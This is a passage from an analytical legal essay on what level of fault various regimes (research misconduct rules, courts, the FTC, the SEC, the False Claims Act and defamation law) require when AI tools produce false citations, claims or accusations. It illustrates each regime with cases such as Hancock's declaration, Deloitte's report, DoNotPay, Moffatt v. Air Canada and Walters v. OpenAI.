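| The AI tool invents references, and nobody had checked this one | Probably not fabrication | Reckless fabrication, if indifference is proved |
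| Nothing about the risk | Not misconduct | Not misconduct, however careless |

The top row is hard to defend as a judgement of blame. Unlike a scientist who recklessly includes an invented article in a review, one who knowingly invents a background reference has lied to readers. But the rule is meant to protect research findings, and universities can still punish other dishonesty under their own policies. NIH can also act on AI use it discovers after awarding a grant, including by disallowing costs, according to Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*.

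Most invented references will never lead to a federal finding. The US Office of Research Integrity reported only two misconduct cases in 2025 (Travis, *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*).

### arXiv, conferences and journals

An audit published in The Lancet found that the share of biomedical papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold increase, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Fabricated references are still rare among all references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000.

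Review articles had the highest rate, and they are also where an invented reference is most likely to count as data. But the audit can't show how many authors were at fault or in what way. The researchers listed paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), intentional misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible causes. Hosseini called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that don't.

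The strictest response came from arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks. After the ban, authors' papers must pass peer review before they can post them on arXiv.

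A careless doctoral student and a deliberate fraudster get the same one-year ban from arXiv, because the penalty does not depend on intent. arXiv also holds every author responsible for the whole paper, including those who never saw the reference list. Dietterich justifies this by saying that readers "can't trust anything in the paper" if its authors did not check what the AI wrote. That is a good reason to reject the paper, but a weaker one for banning a co-author who had reason to think someone else had checked.

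Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The ban also requires incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI use, so it will miss most inaccuracies. Resnik and Hosseini cite an analysis that found errors in almost 17% of quotations in medical publications, about half of them serious. Since scientists often misdescribe real articles themselves, a misdescribed article hardly meets that standard.

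AI conferences have had the same problem. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 hallucinated citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. That is one paper in 95, but the rate is not directly comparable with the Lancet audit's because the methods differed. The organisers replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. ICLR, another leading conference, holds authors responsible for whatever an AI tool writes for them and can reject without review a paper whose authors break its AI policy.

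Journals usually correct or retract a paper, which requires no finding about what the author knew. Resnik and Hosseini report that PLOS ONE retracted a study in which 18 of the 76 references were hallucinated. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom by the editors of one of its journals. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references did not exist or contained errors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Retraction corrects the scientific record, but it can damage a careless author's reputation almost as much as a dishonest one's.

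### *Kohls v. Ellison*

Minnesota restricts the use of deepfakes to influence elections. When two people challenged the law, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with a draft. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he put "[cite]" in his prompts as a reminder to add references later, and did not notice when the model replaced the reminders with invented references. He had meant one of the reminders to stand for an article of his own. He signed the declaration on 1 November 2024, and the challengers moved to exclude it two weeks later.

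Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the motion in part on 10 January 2025. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that Hancock had not intended to cite fake sources and called his explanation plausible. But he had signed the document under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She would not accept false statements in such a document, "innocent or not", and declined to consider a corrected version.

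The evidence best fits negligence. Hancock knew more than almost anyone about the general risk, and he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles. But he apparently didn't realise that the model had supplied any references, so he had no particular reason to suspect these.

Provinzino was deciding whether she could rely on the evidence, so she did not need to determine whether the fake citations were deliberate, reckless or negligent. Excluding the evidence therefore works like strict liability, which makes sense when a judge has to trust an expert on matters she can't easily check. Refusing to accept a corrected version is harsher, since Hancock stood by his conclusions and nobody disputed his expertise. The refusal also penalized Ellison, whose office had not known about the fake citations.

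Provinzino suggested that the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires of lawyers may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output. Other courts have since excluded experts over citations hallucinated by AI. A federal court in Tacoma did so in August 2026 in *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, a month after it sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for his own inaccurate citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

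### Deloitte Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who break the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte charged A$440,000 for its report, published in July 2025. A welfare academic noticed that the footnotes cited works that did not seem to exist, and the Australian Financial Review reported the suspicions on 22 August.

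Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the department quietly uploaded a new version of the report on the Friday before a long weekend. The new version disclosed the use of AI, deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, and removed an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The department published further corrections in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

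The finance department told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the price (Australian Greens, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). Officials called the firm's behaviour "troubling" but not unethical. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the employment department on 14 October.

Nobody made a public finding about who had used the AI tool, who had reviewed the references or what either person knew. The refund was the last instalment under the contract, so its size reflects the payment schedule rather than the degree of fault. A court could have decided whether Deloitte had taken reasonable care, but only if the department had sued. Australia does not license management consultants, so no professional tribunal could examine the people involved as it would a lawyer. Laws against false claims for public money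 might apply to such a report, but they raise the separate question of what the supplier knew when it asked for payment.

On the public evidence, Deloitte was at least negligent. It had sold an independent assurance review, and anyone who looked up the footnotes would have found the problem. Recklessness would require evidence that someone at the firm knew AI had supplied the references and let them through unchecked. The department could probably have obtained that evidence by refusing to negotiate the refund unless Deloitte handed over its drafts and chat logs.

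### West Midlands Police

In October 2025 a safety group led by Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that his force did not use AI. In January 2026 he said an officer had found the match through a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to apologise. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He said he had learned this only the previous Friday and had not intended to mislead anyone.

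Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the Home Secretary two days later. He found eight inaccuracies in the force's advice, including the invented match. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced how the force handled the intelligence. It had looked for evidence to support a ban instead of following the evidence it had. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

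Confirmation bias explains the error but is not a category of fault. Whether the officer was negligent or reckless depends largely on whether they knew that Copilot can generate false information. Cooke's job was to assess the force, and his findings did not settle what the officer knew.

Guildford's denial needs a separate judgement. If somebody told him the match came from Google, he may have believed it. But he spoke for the whole force without qualification, and the committee had been asking about the match since December. He was at least careless not to question the officer properly in that time. By his account, he corrected the statement within three days of learning it was wrong, which counts in his favour.

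The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford, but only the elected police and crime commissioner could dismiss him. Guildford retired on 16 January, before the commissioner had decided. The Independent Office for Police Conduct can still investigate former officers, and a misconduct panel can bar them from returning to policing if it finds that their conduct would have justified dismissal.

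### Who decides, and what they must find

| Person | Who decides | What they must find | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded US researcher | University, then the Office of Research Integrity | At least reckless fabrication of data or results | Loss of federal funding |
| Author on arXiv | arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year ban, then peer review first |
| Author in a journal | Editor or publisher | That the paper is unreliable | Correction or retraction |
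| Expert witness in a US court | Judge | That the evidence is unreliable | Exclusion of the evidence |
| Consultant | The client, unless it sues | Nothing, if the two sides settle | Refund |
| Chief constable in England | Police and crime commissioner | No fixed level of fault | Removal |
| Serving or former police officer in England | Misconduct panel | Misconduct serious enough to justify dismissal | Dismissal or a ban from policing |

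Hancock's declaration would have had very different consequences under other rules in the table. In a federally funded laboratory study, his two invented references would not have been misconduct, because he was careless and the references were not data. On arXiv after May 2026, they could have led to a one-year ban. Both results are defensible. A misconduct finding under the federal rule can end a scientific career, so the rule should require proof of a guilty state of mind. A judge or an editor who only has to decide whether to rely on a document can reasonably act without that proof.

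An excluded declaration or a retracted paper is weak evidence that its author was dishonest, and Deloitte's refund is no evidence that its staff were honest. If nobody investigates what the people involved knew, a careless employee can't clear their name and a reckless one can do the same for the next client. A public body that buys reports could avoid some of these problems by requiring suppliers, in the contract, to name the person who checked the references and to keep their drafts and AI logs for inspection.

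## Companies' false statements to customers, investors and governments

Deloitte's false references apparently came from an AI tool. Other companies have got into trouble over false statements *about* AI tools, usually in their own advertising. It is easier to find out what these companies knew, because a company that advertises a "robot lawyer" is describing its own product and somebody there should know whether the description is true. But when a chatbot tells a customer the wrong refund policy, perhaps nobody at the company has seen the statement.

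The fault required also depends on whom the company misled. In the United States, a company can break the law against misleading customers without any fault. Some rules that protect investors require negligence, and others require something close to fraud. A company that overcharges the government owes the heaviest penalties only if it was at least reckless.

### Customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove what the seller knew, although that knowledge can help show that the point mattered to customers.

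Good intentions are no defence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co.* (1934) concerned Pacific coast manufacturers who sold a kind of yellow pine as "California white pine". The Court assumed they had chosen the name innocently, but held that they were "not relieved by innocence of motive from a duty to conform".

An advertiser also breaks the law by making a factual claim without a reasonable basis, because customers assume that the advertiser has evidence for it. A claim can therefore be deceptive even if it turns out to be true. Lawyers are treated less strictly in practice, and one who files 20 unchecked citations will probably face no consequences if they all happen to be real.

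Fault matters more when the FTC wants money for customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of winning refunds in court. Unless a company broke a specific rule or agrees to pay, the FTC now generally has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

### DoNotPay, Workado and Rytr

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one point for $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, it promised "ironclad" demand letters and offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The service relied partly on ChatGPT. Employees had not tested most of its legal features, and the company had hired no lawyers to test them. An assault victim who wanted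 to sue would have typed a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page letter.

The FTC alleged that the main claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to say how much the company knew. The complaint suggests more than carelessness. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which was investigating the company for practising law without a licence, that the company would drop the "robot lawyer" slogan, but it kept using it. The company knew that it had not tested the service against a human lawyer's work, so repeating the claim after a regulator had questioned it was at least reckless, though the promise does not prove that the chief executive thought the slogan was false.

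DoNotPay settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC (2025) voted 5–0 to approve a final order requiring the company to pay $193,000, about what 5,400 subscribers paid for two months of service. The company also had to notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence.

The FTC used the letters' poor quality as evidence that DoNotPay's advertising was false, but it did not accuse the company of deceiving anyone through the letters. A company that sold the same tool with an honest description would probably not have faced this complaint.

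Workado claimed its detector could distinguish human writing from AI writing with over 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the developer had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic text, and that it recognised non-academic AI-written text only about 53% of the time. The order became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado paid nothing under the order, but it must have reliable evidence for future claims, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

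The case shows why anyone investigating a false filing should be careful with AI detectors. A detector that misses nearly half of AI-written text cannot confirm a lawyer's claim that she wrote her brief herself. Anyone who accuses her because a detector flagged the brief is also relying on an AI tool's output, and should check it.

The third company, Rytr, sold a writing service that could compose customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused it of giving users the means to deceive people, and a majority of the commissioners approved an order banning it from offering a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports.

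The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a supplier can be responsible for customers who deceive the public. It identifies three situations in which this can happen:

- The supplier gives them misleading marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that they will use the product to deceive.

The original complaint fitted none of these. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any deception, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

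The lack of evidence is a better reason for the reversal than Ferguson's argument, in his dissent, that the theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters. That comparison is weak because a pencil does not make up the details in a review. Few people have bought thousands of products, so records of users generating thousands of reviews might have helped to show that Rytr had reason to know what some of them were doing. But the FTC would have needed to trace at least some of those reviews to a shop or website.

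The FTC currently holds a developer responsible for false claims about its own tool even without fault, but holds it responsible for its users' lies mainly if it knew or should have known about them. The rule on users' lies could change, since the FTC's reversal in Rytr followed a White House plan that told it to review orders burdening AI. The rule on a developer's own claims looks more secure, because Ferguson and Holyoak both voted for the DoNotPay order and the Rytr decision cites that order with approval.

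### Investors

The U.S. Supreme Court drew the dividing line in securities law in *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980). Two salesmen at a New York brokerage had told investors that a lawn-care company would soon be selling a small car, which it had no plans to make. The company's lawyer telephoned their supervisor, Aaron, twice to complain. Aaron told one of the salesmen to contact the lawyer and otherwise let them carry on.

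The Court decided what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to prove by comparing the wording of the provisions:

- **Rule 10b-5**, the general ban on securities fraud, rests on a statute about "manipulative or deceptive" devices. Section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act covers schemes "to defraud". Both therefore require scienter, the guilty knowledge needed for fraud.
- **Section 17(a)(2)** covers obtaining money by means of an untrue statement, and section 17(a)(3) covers practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. Neither requires scienter, and courts treat negligence as enough.

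The Supreme Court left open whether recklessness can amount to scienter. Most federal appeals courts have since held that it can. Section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, which protects advisers' clients, requires only negligence.

Suppose a finance director sells shares using a document drafted by an AI tool, which invented a sales figure. If she carelessly failed to check the figure, the SEC could charge her under section 17(a)(2). To charge her under Rule 10b-5, it would have to show that she knew the figure was false or was reckless about it. Investors suing under that rule must also set out facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of such knowledge or recklessness, before they can obtain the company's internal documents.

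The SEC's best-known AI cases concern what companies claimed about AI. In March 2024 the agency announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had said for four years that it used AI and its clients' data to choose investments, but it did not have that capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

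The charges do not show how much either firm knew. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) lists section 206(2) among the charges against both, and that section requires the SEC to show only negligence. But according to the blog SEC Actions, Delphia kept making its false claims after admitting to SEC examiners that they were false and promising to stop. The false claims it made after that admission were deliberate, unless the people writing the advertisements did not know about the admission.

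Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It reported that the system completed a very high share of orders without human intervention, but this figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. The SEC found that workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of orders.

Restaurants might reasonably care only about their own employees' time, so the figure may have had an honest origin. Investors were more likely to care about the cost of the workers abroad. Somebody at Presto presumably knew about those workers, since the company had hired and trained them. Even so, the January 2025 charges were for material misstatements under section 17(a)(2) and faulty reporting, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). Presto had left the Nasdaq stock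 exchange a few months before the charges (SEC, 2025), and it paid no money, according to Perera's *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (2025).

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC also sued him. Saniger had raised more than $40 million from investors for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. The indictment alleges that the true rate of automation was effectively zero, that contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger hid this from investors and most of his employees.

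Both companies allegedly passed off human work as AI, but the cases required very different proof. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that Saniger himself meant to defraud investors, so the allegations of concealment are especially important. The SEC could settle with Presto without establishing what any particular manager knew, so the milder charge is not evidence that Presto's managers were more honest.

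Negligence cases like these may become rarer. The white paper *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* finds that the SEC appears to have shifted its focus towards intentional misconduct since the change of administration in January 2025. If that continues, a company that carelessly exaggerates its AI to investors may face no federal penalty, because private investors cannot sue for negligence under Rule 10b-5.

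### Bills to the government

An American federal agency in the position of Deloitte's client might have considered the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who "knowingly" makes a false claim for government money or uses a false record that is material to one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true, and does not require an intention to defraud. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

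In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a company knowingly submitted a false claim depends on what it actually knew and believed when it submitted the claim. Public health programmes paid pharmacies according to their "usual and customary" prices, and whistleblowers alleged that SuperValu and Safeway had reported higher prices than many customers actually paid. The lower courts ruled for the companies because their interpretation of "usual and customary" was objectively reasonable, whatever they had believed at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, so the companies could not rely on an interpretation that their lawyers thought of later.

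Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to turn recordings of appointments into medical notes and bills. The tool adds an examination that never took place, and the clinic bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, without anyone reading the note.

If the manager knows that the tool has added the examination, she has actual knowledge. If a nurse complains about invented examinations and the manager tells staff to stop comparing notes with recordings, that is deliberate ignorance. If she knows that the tool sometimes invents examinations and sends the bills anyway, she acts with reckless disregard. But if she trusts the tool and nothing has given her reason to doubt it, she is at most negligent, and the Act does not apply to the original bill.

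*SuperValu*'s subjective test makes it harder for the clinic to invent an excuse later, but it also protects a manager who never thought about the risk. A clinic that knows little about its software is therefore better off under this test than one that audits it and finds mistakes. The Court expressly left open whether overlooking an obvious risk also counts as reckless disregard, which is the most important unanswered question for unreviewed AI records.

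Two things reduce that advantage. A manager is deliberately ignorant if she avoids audits because she suspects what they would find. Medicare providers must also return overpayments within 60 days of identifying them, so a clinic that learns of the error later and knowingly keeps the money can breach the Act.

The penalties could be very large when a tool repeats a mistake. The Act imposes damages of three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. If the clinic recklessly sent 500 bills that were each $40 too high, the government would lose $20,000. The clinic would owe $60,000 in damages and at least $7 million in penalties, though a court might reduce the total under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

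The case against a consultant who supplied a report with invented references would be harder. The government would have to prove that someone at the firm knew the references were invented, or was reckless about whether they were, by the time the firm asked for payment. It would also have to prove that the references were material to the decision to pay. The government's case would be weaker if the agency kept the report and paid most of the bill after learning about the references.

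### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued the best-known decision on a false statement by a company's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

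In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

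Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

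The finding of negligence rests on very little evidence. Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how it had tested or monitored the chatbot, so he seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer and the contradictory web page. That inference is fair when a company offers no explanation, but it comes close to strict liability. An airline that could show regular testing and a low error rate would have a real defence to negligence, although the customer would have lost just as much money.

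The chatbot may not have used generative AI. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have written the false answer in advance. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling's reasoning should still apply to generative AI, because Rivers held the airline responsible for its website without asking how the chatbot produced its words. But small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and neither side had a lawyer to argue the point fully.

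A warning under the chat window might have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable, although a company that invites customers to ask a chatbot about its prices can hardly expect them to ignore the answers. The warning would not necessarily protect a company from American regulators, since the FTC warned in its 1983 letter that disclaimers may not cure a misleading message.

### Since *Moffatt*

Regulators have mostly pursued companies over what they tell customers about a tool's reliability. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, a figure the attorney general thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

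In the European Union, a company can break the law by misleading consumers, even unintentionally. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in June 2025 into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not help a passenger who overpaid for a ticket.

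Since April 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. A company can break the rules without intending to mislead. The same is true of Australia's ban on misleading conduct, which courts there were applying to automated recommendations before *Moffatt*. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered the hotel-comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for highlighting offers as good deals when its algorithm favoured the booking sites that paid it more.

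These consumer laws suit chatbots better than negligent misrepresentation does. A customer can keep a screenshot of a wrong answer but cannot find out how carefully the company tested its software, so requiring proof of carelessness puts the burden on the person with the least information. For a refund of C$650.88, it makes more sense to hold the company to what its chatbot said and investigate fault only when someone wants to punish the company.

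### The standards compared

| Regime | Fault required | Who must prove it | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5: company's own claims | None | FTC | Order to stop; refunds if the company agrees or the FTC proves more |
| FTC Act, section 5: customers' deception | Usually knowledge or reason to know, unless the supplier's material or product is itself deceptive | FTC | As above |
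| Securities Act, sections 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | SEC | Civil penalty; order to stop |
| Advisers Act, section 206(2) | Negligence | SEC | Civil penalty; censure; order to stop |
| Rule 10b-5 | Scienter, which most appeals courts hold to include recklessness | SEC or investors | Civil penalty, or damages to investors |
| Criminal securities fraud | Wilful deception | Prosecutors, beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 20 years in prison under the charge against Saniger |
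| False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Government or whistleblower | Three times the loss, plus a penalty for each claim |
| Negligent misrepresentation in British Columbia | Negligence | Customer | Compensation |

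## False statements about people: defamation by AI systems

When Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt about a refund, he both read the false statement and suffered the loss. Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements made to others, so the victim may never have used the AI tool. The defendant is usually the developer, which can't blame someone for carelessly signing off on the text, because no human chose the words or read them before the user did.

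### Negligence and actual malice

In the United States, how much fault a claimant must prove depends on how prominent the claimant is. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors about how police in Montgomery, Alabama, treated civil rights protesters, and a jury awarded a city commissioner $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures.

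The test of recklessness for actual malice is subjective, and spite is not part of it. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the publisher must have seriously doubted that the statement was true and published it anyway. A failure to investigate is not enough by itself, but the Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that purposely avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

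Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states choose the standard for private claimants, as long as it requires some fault. If the statement concerns a public matter, a private claimant who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury.

### Whose mind counts

A user does nothing wrong by asking an AI tool an honest question and keeping the answer private, but one who repeats a false accusation in public becomes a publisher too. A court would separately judge what that user knew.

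When the publisher is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's files contained stories that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court said this did not prove that the responsible staff knew of the errors. By the same reasoning, a developer does not know that a statement is false just because the correct facts appear somewhere in its model's training data.

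Developers know that their models make some false statements. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions about named people a day, and one answer in 1,000 contains a false accusation. The developer can be almost certain that the chatbot will make about 10,000 false accusations a day, but it has good reason to think that any particular answer is harmless. Actual malice concerns the particular statement in the lawsuit, so certainty about the total doesn't establish it.

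It is fair to judge a lawyer more strictly than a developer with the same general knowledge, because she can look up her citations and nobody can read ten million answers a day. But the developer can build automatic checks, and leaving out a reasonable one may be negligent.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was invented, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. He did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

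Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. She gave three independent reasons (Tedone, 2026, *AI one year on*).

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. This reasoning depends heavily on who the reader was, because a homeowner who looks up a builder on Google has none of Riehl's reasons for doubt.

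The second reason was lack of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took". Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. He was also a public figure, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that his failure to prove negligence also defeated his claim of actual malice.

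Finally, Walters admitted under questioning that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

AEI, a Washington think tank, published a commentary welcoming the ruling because it encourages developers to be open about their products' faults. Eric Goldman's blog is more cautious, noting that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard it must meet. The negligence ruling is narrow. A claimant would have a much better case than Walters did if they could identify a precaution that other developers take and show that it would have prevented the false statement.

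### Wolf River Electric and Robby Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued Wolf River.

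In its complaint, Wolf River blames Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, and alleges that none of the sources they cited contained the accusation. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company can point to lost business and does not appear to be a public figure. If it is not, it would need to prove only negligence.

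Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No ruling on fault appears to have followed.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August. In October he sued Google in Delaware. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), he complained of a "biography" that portrayed him as a child rapist and serial sexual abuser.

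In July 2026 Google lost its motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The court did not find Google at fault. It accepted Starbuck's allegations as true, as Delaware's rules require at this stage, and asked only whether he could conceivably win. Starbuck and Google agreed, for this motion, that he was a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice.

His weakest evidence comes from the AI itself. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. These statements should count for very little at trial unless Google's records support them, because a system that invents criminal convictions can also invent a confession. Adams, however, would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the system could examine its own design and report it accurately.

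His warnings to Google are better evidence. In December 2023 he complained on X about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. She wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October.

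Google argued that its lawyers were not the people responsible for the AI's output. Adams replied that managing such a system is "certainly a team effort" and left the question, which could decide the case, until both sides have exchanged evidence. If a lawyer at Google knew that a statement was false and an engineer had the power to stop it, combining the lawyer's knowledge with the engineer's power would repeat the mistake of the collective finding in *Lacey v. State Farm*. But a company that sends complaints to people who can't act on them, so that the engineers never hear about the complaints, is consciously avoiding the truth.

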